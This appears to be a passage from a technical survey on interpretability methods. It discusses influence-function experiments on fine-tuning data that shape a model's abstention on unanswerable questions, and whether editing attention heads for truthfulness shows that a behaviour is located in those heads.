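1. Use EK-FAC influence functions to score each fine-tuning example by its effect on the likelihood of abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions.
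2. Select the 2.5% of examples that should encourage abstention most, and the 2.5% that should discourage it most.
3. Delete the selected examples, double their weight, or keep their questions and rewrite their answers.
4. Fine-tune again from the same starting model with the data in the same order, and measure how often the model abstains on other unanswerable questions.

One example with a high score pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. Another, with a very low score, pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

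Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The models abstained more when the new answers abstained and less when they didn't, and both effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples often caused a large early shift that later faded, while the effect of rewriting the supposedly harmful ones could keep growing. Gemma3-4B was an exception, since rewriting its supposedly harmful examples didn't produce the largest final change.

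Some familiar limits of influence scores may explain why deletion had so little effect. The scores describe tiny changes in a training example's weight, and they concern the likelihood of particular answers, not how often the model abstains. The remaining 97.5% of the data may also have taught the same behaviour. The ranking is also relative, so even the top example can have a very small effect.

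Rewriting an answer can have a large effect even when the original answer had almost none. Suppose training on an answer raises the log-likelihood of abstaining by 0.1, and training on one that declines the same question would raise it by 2. Deleting the example lowers the log-likelihood by 0.1 and doubling its weight adds roughly 0.1, but rewriting it to decline adds 1.9. The effect of rewriting depends mainly on how closely the question resembles the unanswerable ones. Such questions may be concentrated at both ends of the influence ranking, which would explain why rewriting worked at both ends.

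Deletion was more effective in Kowal and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, probably because the bad behaviour came from the deliberately harmful half of each dataset. In ordinary fine-tuning, a behaviour such as abstention probably comes from many more kinds of example.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that changing a part of the model in a particular way can change the behaviour. Researchers often go further and conclude that the behaviour is located in that part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how misleading this conclusion can be, using an edit that makes a 7-billion-parameter language model answer more truthfully.

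The original version of this edit trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Editing these heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness than it seems, because the vectors come from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used gradient descent to search for the best edit at each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 worked this well when edited alone, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

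Probes show only that information is present in a head, so heads chosen by ablation or patching might be better places to edit. Either way, a researcher who wants to claim that an edit worked because of its location has to compare that location with random ones, using the best edit available at each. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the attribution is stronger, whether the behaviour could have been changed elsewhere, or whether another location would have been a better choice.

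An edit can test an attribution score more directly if the score predicts the effect of that same edit, as COAR scores do for ablations. Ablating any component, even one with a low score, then tests the scores. Luo and colleagues' weak results from deletion are likewise evidence that influence scores predict the effects of deletion poorly. Their success with rewriting shows that the scores can find useful examples to change, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate, because an influence score doesn't predict anything about an answer that wasn't in the training data.
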